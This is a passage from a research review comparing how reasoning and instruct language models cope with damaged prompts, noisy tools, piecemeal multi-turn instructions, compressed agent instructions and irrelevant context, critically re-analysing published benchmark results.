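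### Noisy users and unreliable tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to existing agent tests, based on common kinds of noise found in logs of real interactions. User noise includes vague or contradictory requests, irrelevant details and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data, wrong facts, misleading notes and useless extra output.

In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The clean tool output lists an economy ticket with one bag. In one noisy version, the service is unavailable. In another, the output wrongly lists first class and three bags. A third gives the right number but adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free.

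A language model *G* generates the noise under a system prompt *θ*. The researchers chose the prompt that did the most damage to a strong reference agent:

*θ*\* = the *θ* that maximises damage(reference agent, *G*(*x*; *θ*)), provided the task can still be solved

where *x* is a user message or a tool output. They then used the same prompt for all 24 models. Their example of a reference agent is o3, which could have tilted the noise against reasoning models. But o3 kept 81% of its score under tool noise on one of the benchmarks, τ²-Bench, more than any other model.

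τ²-Bench covers customer service, and VitaBench covers everyday tasks such as deliveries. A third set, Search, has questions that require facts from several documents, and it received only tool noise. Each model attempted every task four times. The robustness score is the relative drop with its sign reversed, so a fall from 71% to 48% gives −0.32.

Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models were less robust than non-thinking models in most scenarios, though Delivery was an exception. They show the group robustness scores only in a chart, and the groups aren't matched. For example, GPT-5.2 and o3 appear only in the thinking group, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 only in the non-thinking group.

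Six models appear in both modes: GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of each model's clean score lost to noise, calculated from the paper's main results. The matched comparison excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro because its results in the two modes are almost identical, which suggests that the switch between modes may not have worked.

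| Test and noise | All non-thinking | All thinking | Six models, off | Six models, on | Extra drop in the six (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, tools | 38% | 31% | 37% | 32% | −0.7 |
| τ²-Bench, users | 13% | 10% | 12% | 12% | +0.7 |
| VitaBench, tools | 26% | 20% | 26% | 25% | +0.8 |
| VitaBench, users | 21% | 17% | 23% | 20% | −0.3 |
| Search, tools | 18% | 22% | 20% | 22% | +1.7 |

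These figures don't support the paper's conclusion. The thinking group lost a smaller share of its score in every row except Search. In the six matched models, thinking increased the average drop by only 0.4 points, and the models kept a larger share of their score with thinking on in 18 of the 30 comparisons. Scores often varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so differences this small are weak evidence. The gap on Search comes almost entirely from Qwen3-Max, which fell from 49% to 33% with thinking on and from 31% to 24% with it off.

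The chart divides the results by scenario, which might explain some of the disagreement, but the detailed results appear to contain copying errors. In the airline tasks, 15 of the 16 models have identical scores for vague user requests and misleading tool outputs, and the other model's scores differ by only 0.1 points. The Delivery exception also looks odd, because noise designed to lower scores raised them in both groups. Averaged over the five kinds of user noise, non-thinking models rose from 37.3% to 39.0% and thinking models from 38.8% to 42.4%, so this isn't good evidence that thinking protects against noise.

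Wang and colleagues report that, in the transcripts, reasoning models often mistook noise for an important clue and built a logical-looking explanation around it. Given the suitcase request, a model might treat the note about other passengers as a rule and tell the customer to bring a second bag. Wang and colleagues attribute this to clean training data. But they don't report how often it occurred, or how often the same models did it with thinking off, so the failure could be real but no more common in reasoning models.

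### A question revealed one piece at a time

Users often leave facts out of their first message and supply them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. The first piece always gives the general aim. The sprint problem might become:

1. How far does James run in a week?
2. He trains 3 times a week.
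3. He does 3 sprints each time.
4. Each sprint is 60 metres.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. In each turn it revealed at most one piece of the instruction, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The tested model could therefore make several attempts, an advantage it didn't have when it received the whole instruction at once.

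The study covered 15 models and 600 instructions, with ten conversations for each instruction in each setting. The tasks were writing Python programs, querying databases, calling software functions, solving GSM8K problems, captioning tables and summarizing long documents. Revealing the instructions piece by piece lowered scores by an average of 39%. Giving the same pieces together as a bulleted list preserved 95% of the original score, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss.

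To separate ability from consistency, Laban and colleagues calculated three numbers from the ten scores for each instruction:

average performance = mean score

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models mostly become less consistent rather than less capable. But the measures exaggerate this contrast on tasks where answers are only right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in six of ten conversations has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it solved the problem in only three, both scores would still be 100, even though its average had halved.

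Laban and colleagues found that the two models they class as reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated much as the others did. The table compares them with two OpenAI instruct models. The last two columns cover the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

| Model | Kind | Score kept, all six tasks | Instruction at once → in pieces | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 64.1% | 87.5 → 52.9 | 39% |
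| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 60.8% | 96.0 → 54.3 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruct | 61.8% | 94.0 → 63.1 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | Instruct | 57.9% | 93.0 → 59.1 | 36% |

On all six tasks, the two reasoning models kept an average of 62.5% of their scores, compared with 60.8% for the other 13 models. But o3's figure depends heavily on summarisation, where it kept 86% of its score and GPT-4.1 kept 50%. On the right-or-wrong tasks, both reasoning models lost a larger share of their scores than the two OpenAI instruct models did, though their losses were within the other 13 models' range of 33% to 54%.

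None of these is a matched comparison, and some of the other 13 may also have been reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, which kept 64.5% of its score here, is in both the thinking and non-thinking groups of *AgentNoiseBench*. Some of o3's clean scores are also suspiciously low. It solved only 81.6% of the complete GSM8K problems, fewer than Phi-4, a much weaker instruct model, so part of its result may reflect how the test extracted answers.

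The study suggests that reasoning could hurt in conversation by making replies longer. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A model that assumes 100-metre sprints in the second turn may keep using that number after the user gives the real length, because its earlier answer is still in the conversation. This is only a possible explanation, since the study didn't test whether shortening a reasoning model's replies improved its score.

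Repeating the user's information helped, but this experiment included only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A final message that restated every piece raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored with the original instruction. Restating all the earlier pieces at every turn, which is more realistic because nobody knows which turn will be the last, raised the score only to 65.3%.

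### Has the problem shrunk in newer models?

The accuracy loss seems to have shrunk a little in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team ran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Performance improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. These averages don't separate thinking from non-thinking modes, so they can't show whether reasoning contributed to the improvement.

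*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that some of the original loss could come from the order of the pieces. It says that Laban and colleagues shuffled them at random, so a variable might be changed before it was defined, and it therefore reveals them in logical order. Laban and colleagues, however, describe a simulated user that picks whichever piece fits best. The follow-up also drops the captioning and summary tasks, on which models often scored near the minimum even with complete instructions.

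Two training studies suggest that the loss in conversations is avoidable. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on GSM8K problems split into pieces. The models learned to keep a short, regularly updated memory instead of rereading the whole conversation. Their accuracy improved on those problems, on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts. They also outperformed models trained on full histories when both received the full history, so a shorter input can't be the only reason for the gain.

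*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models on their own answers to complete instructions and taught them to hold off answering in the intermediate turns. It concludes that this training can largely close the gap. If that holds up, how a model is trained to handle incomplete requests may matter more than whether it writes a long chain of thought.

### Compressing an agent's instructions

Agents also receive long sets of standing instructions that list their tools, rules and the exact format for each action. In *Control Under Compression*, Hou and Yang (2026) compressed nine such sets and measured whether agents still completed their tasks. Their benchmark, CompressAgent, covers 225 tasks and 15,525 runs. With the full instructions, agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs. The table shows success rates at each retention ratio (the share of the instructions kept).

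| Compression method | 75% kept | 50% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 92.7 | 37.8 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Keep whole sections, by priority | 92.4 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| Keep rules along with those they depend on | 80.4 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Keep only the beginning | 55.4 | 22.1 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| LLMLingua | – | 10.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

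Hou and Yang disabled thinking in all three Qwen models they tested, so their study can't show whether reasoning helps. Their success rate of about 92% with 75% of the text is for instruct models, and only two of the four methods tested at that ratio reached it.

Retrying doesn't help an agent much when its instructions are damaged. Each agent could take up to ten actions, but it couldn't call a tool whose name was missing from its instructions. LLMLingua removed at least one required name from all 27 sets of instructions it compressed. Johnson found the same weakness in compressed programming prompts. Of the failed agent runs, 80% failed while using a tool and 20% failed because the agent's output was unreadable.

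Running this benchmark with thinking on would be a useful test, but it would need a higher cap than Hou and Yang's 1,024 tokens per response.

Compressing an agent's history, by contrast, may help by removing earlier mistakes. *ACON* (2025) describes a GPT-4.1-mini agent that kept trying to reach files without logging in properly. After the paper's method shortened the history to the relevant facts, including how to log in, the agent deleted the files as instructed, but this is only one case.

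### Do reasoning models ask for what they need?

An agent can get a missing fact by asking for it and then continue the task, whereas a single-question test ends once the model correctly abstains. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much asking helps. It removes information from long tasks and gives agents a user-question tool that has access to the original instructions, then records how often agents ask and how much their performance improves per question.

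*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used incomplete office tasks from that benchmark, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 first asked on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude 50%. By then an agent may already have done a good deal of work based on a guess. The three models come from different developers, so these rates don't show whether thinking makes a model more likely to ask.

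*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reports that reasoning models often focused on their own reasoning and neglected the environment they were supposed to interact with. This gives some reason to expect them to ask fewer questions and check less in agent tasks. The paper's evidence includes individual examples from older models such as DeepSeek-R1.

A more controlled test, *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), varied how much the same customer-service agents thought before replying. More thinking didn't reliably improve performance or make the visible replies longer, and in several settings the replies became shorter. The customer sees only the reply, so if an agent raises a doubt only in its private thinking, the customer won't know to supply a missing fact. However, the test controlled thinking through a tool and written instructions, so a model's trained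 reasoning mode might behave differently.

Measuring this also requires a clear rule for what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), which compares complete and incomplete versions of the same agent tasks, counts only explicit requests for relevant information or permission. It doesn't count checking a tool's result again, although that may be the right response to a baggage allowance that looks wrong. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no awareness of the problem. A study could apply these categories to one model with thinking on and off, and count repeated tool calls separately. That would show whether reasoning makes an agent more or less likely to ask or check again when information is missing or looks wrong.

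## Why might a long chain of thought make a model more fragile, or less?

A damaged prompt could hurt a reasoning model more because extra steps give it more chances to go wrong, or less because they give it more chances to notice a mistake. Researchers have also proposed explanations based on the rewards used in training, the tidiness of training prompts and the effect of surrounding text on how long a model thinks. Most of the relevant experiments used intact prompts, so they test parts of these explanations but not whether they apply to damaged prompts.

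### Does a misreading do more harm in a longer chain?

Zhu and colleagues suggested that thinking made typos worse because a longer chain carries an early misreading through more steps. A simple model shows that this isn't enough. Suppose a chain of thought is either on track or off track after each step. If it is on track, the next step sends it off with probability *e*. If it is off track, the next step brings it back with probability *c*. The probability *w* of being off track then changes as follows:

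*w*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)*w*ₖ + *e*(1 − *w*ₖ)

Now suppose the damage makes the model misread the prompt at the start with probability *m* and changes nothing else. Subtracting the clean case (*w*₀ = 0) from the damaged one (*w*₀ = *m*) gives the drop after *k* steps:

drop = *m*(1 − *e* − *c*)ᵏ

The drop can't exceed *m*, and it shrinks as the chain gets longer. If a model has read James's 3 sprints as 8, its answer is already wrong, so mistakes in later steps can't lower its accuracy on that problem any further.

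A damaged prompt hurts a longer chain more only if it keeps causing new mistakes, perhaps because the model rereads the same garbled sentence at each step. Typos that divert the model's attention, or noise that agents invent explanations for, could have this effect. The table compares the two cases using invented figures and an error rate of 1% per step for a clean prompt.

| Effect of the damage | Chance of correction per step | Drop after 5 steps | Drop after 50 steps |
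|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of prompts misread at the start | 0% | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| 20% of prompts misread at the start | 5% | 14.7 | 0.9 |
| Error rate per step rises to 2% | 0% | 4.7 | 24.1 |
| Error rate per step rises to 2% | 5% | 4.3 | 11.9 |

A model's chance of correcting a misreading should depend on how the prompt was damaged. The rest of the sentence shows that "sprnits" means "sprints", but nothing in *James runs 3 sprints 60* contradicts the answer 180. A long chain should therefore help more with typos than with deleted facts. GPT-5.4's average drop was larger with thinking on, which doesn't fit this prediction unless the gap was due to chance or the typos kept causing new errors.

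*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) tested whether altered prompts cause larger losses on questions that need more reasoning steps. Contrary to its hypothesis, the losses were similar regardless of the number of steps, varying by only five to ten percent. This is evidence against the idea that each step introduces new errors, though the number of steps a question needs isn't the same as the length of the chain a model writes.

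There is also a mathematical argument that longer chains reduce the effect of a changed prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat each step as a function of the prompt and the model's previous internal state. If the prompt changes by an amount *δ*, they limit the resulting change *ε* after *K* steps to

‖*ε*‖ ≤ [*Aγ*ᴷ + *C*(1 − *γ*ᴷ)/(1 − *γ*)] ‖*δ*‖

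Here *γ* limits how much of a difference in the previous state survives a step, *C* limits how much the changed prompt adds at each step, and *A* is the largest relative change after the first step. They assume that *γ* is below 1 and conclude that the limit falls as *K* grows, without reaching zero. But the first step starts from the same blank state for both prompts, so by their definitions *A* can't exceed *C*, and the limit rises with *K*. With *γ* = 0.5 and *A* = *C* = 1, the factor in brackets is 1.5 for one step and approaches 2 as the chain gets longer. The argument therefore shows that the change stays bounded, without showing that more steps reduce it.

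Their experiments do favour the reasoning model in one matched pair. On the MATH benchmark, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers varied less across prompt wordings than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.158 against 0.366, where 0 means the same answer every time). It was also more accurate (64.8% against 45.8%), which may explain some of the difference, because a model that is usually right will usually give the same answer. The main test also used a separately generated set of prompts for each model.

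### What happens when a chain goes wrong partway?

Inserting a mistake into a chain tests more directly how often a model recovers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this with nine open reasoning models. They started with correct chains for 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had solved. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, altered the text and had the same model continue it eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

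Some alterations replaced the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph, the start of an unrelated chain, or random characters. Others added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The models recovered nearly every time in most conditions, and the results were similar on science and logic problems. Small models did worse. Changes near the beginning of the chain did more harm, which somewhat supports the idea that early mistakes matter most.

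In a further test, one model continued another's altered chain from the 30% mark. QwQ-32B passed on 97.1% of problems when it took over from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but the smaller model passed on only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ. Recovery depended mainly on the model that continued the chain and very little on the one that started it.

Models often recovered by expressing doubt. One model, given a false fact about multiplying by 9, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most alterations, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

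Two further results suggest that expressing doubt helps models recover from disruptions to their reasoning. Having an instruct model paraphrase the chain so far removed much of the hesitant wording and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains afterwards, by 22% to 62%. Adding "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised the pass rate on logic problems by 20.5 points. Adding it after an early wrong step raised the rate by only 0.9 points, perhaps because models already recovered from most wrong steps.

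Recovery can take many extra tokens. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by 53% to 665%, so a model that would have recovered could reach a tight token cap first and be scored as failing.

The experiment made recovery easier by leaving the problem intact. One model dismissed a passage about slavery and the Civil War by noting that its problem was about a two-digit number. But if a compressor has deleted the second 3 from the sprint problem, a model that checks its work against the prompt will only confirm the wrong answer.

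The main experiment included no instruct models, but von Recum and colleagues tested the reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on finding the first error in a written solution. The table gives each version's accuracy.

| Task in the written solution | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 38.1 | 15.2 |
| Logical deduction | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 76.4 | 76.0 |
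| Tracking shuffled objects | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Sorting words | 50.8 | 2.8 |

The Thinking version scored far higher than the Instruct version on three tasks and level with it on the other two, including arithmetic, the task closest to a word problem. The Instruct version's score on word sorting is so low that unreadable answers may have contributed to it.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that models recovered much less well when the mistake was in a solution they were given. They gave 13 models the first part of a GSM8K solution, with and without an error, and asked them to finish it. They used 100 problems for each kind of error. A wrong equation lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%. In one problem, the supplied solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

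| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Other changes did less harm. Skipping steps lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points, and adding irrelevant ones lowered them by 0.4. Changing the units lowered scores by 8.6 points, but many questions didn't specify which unit to use, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

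Aravindan and Kejriwal relate recovery to model size and don't compare reasoning models with instruct models. Across the two studies, R1-Distill-Llama-8B passed 94.0% of the time after alterations at the 30% mark, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares its base, fell to 61% after a wrong equation. But the first test altered the model's own chain, used problems the model was known to be able to solve, and allowed three failures in eight. Those differences could account for much of the gap, so the gap isn't good evidence that reasoning training improved recovery.

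### Does self-correction go with right answers?

The case for greater robustness is that a long chain leaves room to restate a damaged prompt, try more than one reading and go back when the numbers stop making sense. Reasoning models do correct themselves much more often than instruct models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* also measured whether this went with correct answers, using a quantity it calls lift:

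lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

In language models, self-correction had a lift of +12.4 points, testing hypotheses +1.0, and admitting uncertainty −13.9. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because models may hesitate and correct themselves more on difficult problems.

The researchers generated eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems and compared responses to the same problem, to hold difficulty constant. Self-correction went with a gain of 26.7 points in the thinking model and 7.8 in the instruct model. Admitting uncertainty made almost no difference in the thinking model. Revising an earlier step is therefore a fairly good sign that a model will get the answer right, unlike saying "maybe".

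On MATH-500, reasoning models also recovered more often after a visible failure such as an invalid inference, still reaching the right answer in 40.8% of such cases, compared with 17.8% for instruct models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, instruct models recovered more often (24.5% against 11.1%) and scored higher overall. The paper's explanation is that this test rewards quick recognition of an argument's form more than extended work.

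GPT-4o labelled the behaviours and failures after seeing the correct answer. A judge that knows an answer is wrong may look harder for a failure, which could distort the recovery rates. This matters less for self-correction, which is usually plain from the text, and other judges agreed with those labels reasonably well. The paper also warns that lift doesn't show cause and effect.

All these prompts were undamaged. Tests show that self-correction tends to accompany right answers, but we can still only infer that it helps with damaged prompts, because fixing an arithmetic slip is different from revising the reading of a sentence. The speech-transcript test, in which thinking helped two of three models repair technical terms, is closer to testing this. A more direct test would count how often a model first misreads a typo in its chain of thought and later changes its reading.

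### Why training can reward a guess

A different explanation is needed for missing facts, where the model should stop instead of solving the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students sitting an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, the expected rewards are

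guess: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*

abstain: 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p*, the probability of guessing correctly, is above zero, and the same score when *p* is zero. If the sprint length is missing but the answer key still has 540, a 5% chance of guessing 540 gives an expected score of 0.05, while pointing out the gap scores zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this, and so does a reward for abstaining. With a penalty *λ* and an abstention reward *a*, a guess is worth *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*). It beats abstaining only when

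*p* > (*λ* + *a*)/(1 + *λ*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and no reward for abstaining, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%. An abstention reward of 0.3 with no penalty lowers it to 30%. If abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, guessing is never better than abstaining.

In experiments, such rewards have changed models' behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA. It was also right more often when it did answer: its accuracy on those questions went up from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, while on GPQA it reached 60.9%, compared with 49.4% before training. By the formula, that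 reward alone would favour abstaining on everything, so something else in the training must have prevented this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the abstention reward and found that moderate values could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

This incentive may not explain the gap between reasoning and instruct models, because instruct models face it too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Olmo 3 Instruct also went through reinforcement learning. The incentive would explain the gap only if reasoning models received more of this training or responded to it more strongly.

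The Tülu 3 results only partly support this explanation, because abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply before reinforcement learning began. The explanation also doesn't cover typos or mild compression, where the question still has an answer and the model should try to give it.

### Do clean training prompts leave models unprepared?

Reasoning models learn largely from curated problems with complete, well-formed wording, so they may get little practice with damaged prompts. If so, training on such prompts should make them more robust. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested that idea in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, but they used ordinary instruction tuning and no reasoning models.

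They fine-tuned four base models on about 123,000 instructions, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were damaged. They damaged the instructions by misspelling, shuffling, inserting, replacing or deleting words, or by removing only function words such as "the". The table shows scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when every test instruction was damaged.

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Clean instructions | All instructions damaged |
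|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B behaved as the explanation predicts. Fine-tuning on clean data made it worse at handling damaged instructions, and using damaged training data reversed most of that loss. The other three models improved after fine-tuning on clean data, and adding damage to the data raised their scores by at most another 0.7 points. On MMLU, the largest gain from fully damaged training data was 1.4 points, for the larger Llama model.

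The GSM8K results are harder to use because accuracy shouldn't rise as more prompts are damaged. After clean fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.6% with no prompts damaged, 12.6% with a quarter damaged and 44.6% with all damaged. This pattern would make sense if the intermediate scores counted correct answers only on the damaged prompts but divided by the size of the whole test set.

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise in training discourages models from relying on exact wording. The gains in instruct models are small and uneven, so they offer limited support for this. The idea that tidy training prompts make reasoning models in particular more fragile will remain conjecture until someone tests it by adding typos and deletions to the problems used in reasoning training.

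### Does surrounding text cut the checking short?

In the test of Qwen3.5-27B described earlier, a long irrelevant passage shortened the model's output much more with thinking on than with thinking off. *Reasoning Shift* found the same shortening in all five reasoning models in its main test. The paper placed Shakespeare's plays before a problem, put two problems in one prompt, or asked the problem after an unrelated one in the same conversation.

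Shorter chains sometimes came with lower accuracy. On 400 olympiad problems, the Shakespeare text cut gpt-oss-120b's average chain from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. But in the case with the largest reduction, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond after an earlier unrelated question, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. In a separate test on 30 problems, the losses were mostly on the harder ones.

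The long passage shortened Qwen3-32B's chains of thought mostly after the first candidate answer. The part before that answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%, which suggests the model was checking less.

The researchers tested whether the surrounding text was responsible by removing the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains and having the model write them again, so the earlier reasoning was identical in every condition. With no extra text in the prompt, 21% of the chains ended within those 64 tokens. With about 16,000 extra tokens, 46% did, and the word "wait" appeared about half as often. The model also gave the same partial solutions higher confidence scores when irrelevant text surrounded them. This is good causal evidence that extra text makes the model check its work less, but it doesn't identify what happens inside the model or test the attention dilution that Golikov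 and colleagues propose.

Less checking doesn't fully explain the lost accuracy. At the end of chains written with the Shakespeare text, the researchers added an instruction to check everything again.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With Shakespeare | Told to recheck, text kept | Told to recheck, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

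Removing the irrelevant text reversed most of Gemma's loss but little of Qwen's. Differences of a few points on 400 problems are uncertain.

A fine-tuning experiment showed more clearly that keeping chains of thought long does not necessarily preserve accuracy. The researchers trained an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think on examples that often included irrelevant text. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation cut the model's chains on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,611. Afterwards, the chains shrank only from 2,869 to 2,606, but accuracy still fell by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before the training.

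In the same paper, Olmo-3-7B-Think lost more points of accuracy on MATH-500 than Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in all three settings. This is a matched comparison, though the paper doesn't present it as one.

| Change to the prompt | Think | Instruct | Extra drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second problem in the same prompt | 95.2 → 92.1 | 91.2 → 89.1 | +1.0 |
| Long irrelevant passage | 95.2 → 93.2 | 91.2 → 89.8 | +0.6 |
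| Earlier unrelated conversation | 95.2 → 92.2 | 91.2 → 90.5 | +2.3 |

If the scores come from 500 independent answers, the standard error of each extra drop is about 2.4 points, so none is clearly different from zero. The instruct model's replies became longer in all three settings, while the reasoning model's chains of thought became shorter.

These experiments added text to complete problems, whereas compression removes text, and a missing premise made DeepSeek-R1's chains much longer. The evidence therefore supports the explanation for long documents and conversations, but it is conjecture for a short damaged prompt on its own. A mistyped request late in a long conversation could combine both problems, because the model might misread the request and be less likely to check its reading. Adding typos to the problems that follow the Shakespeare text, with thinking on and off, would test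 this.
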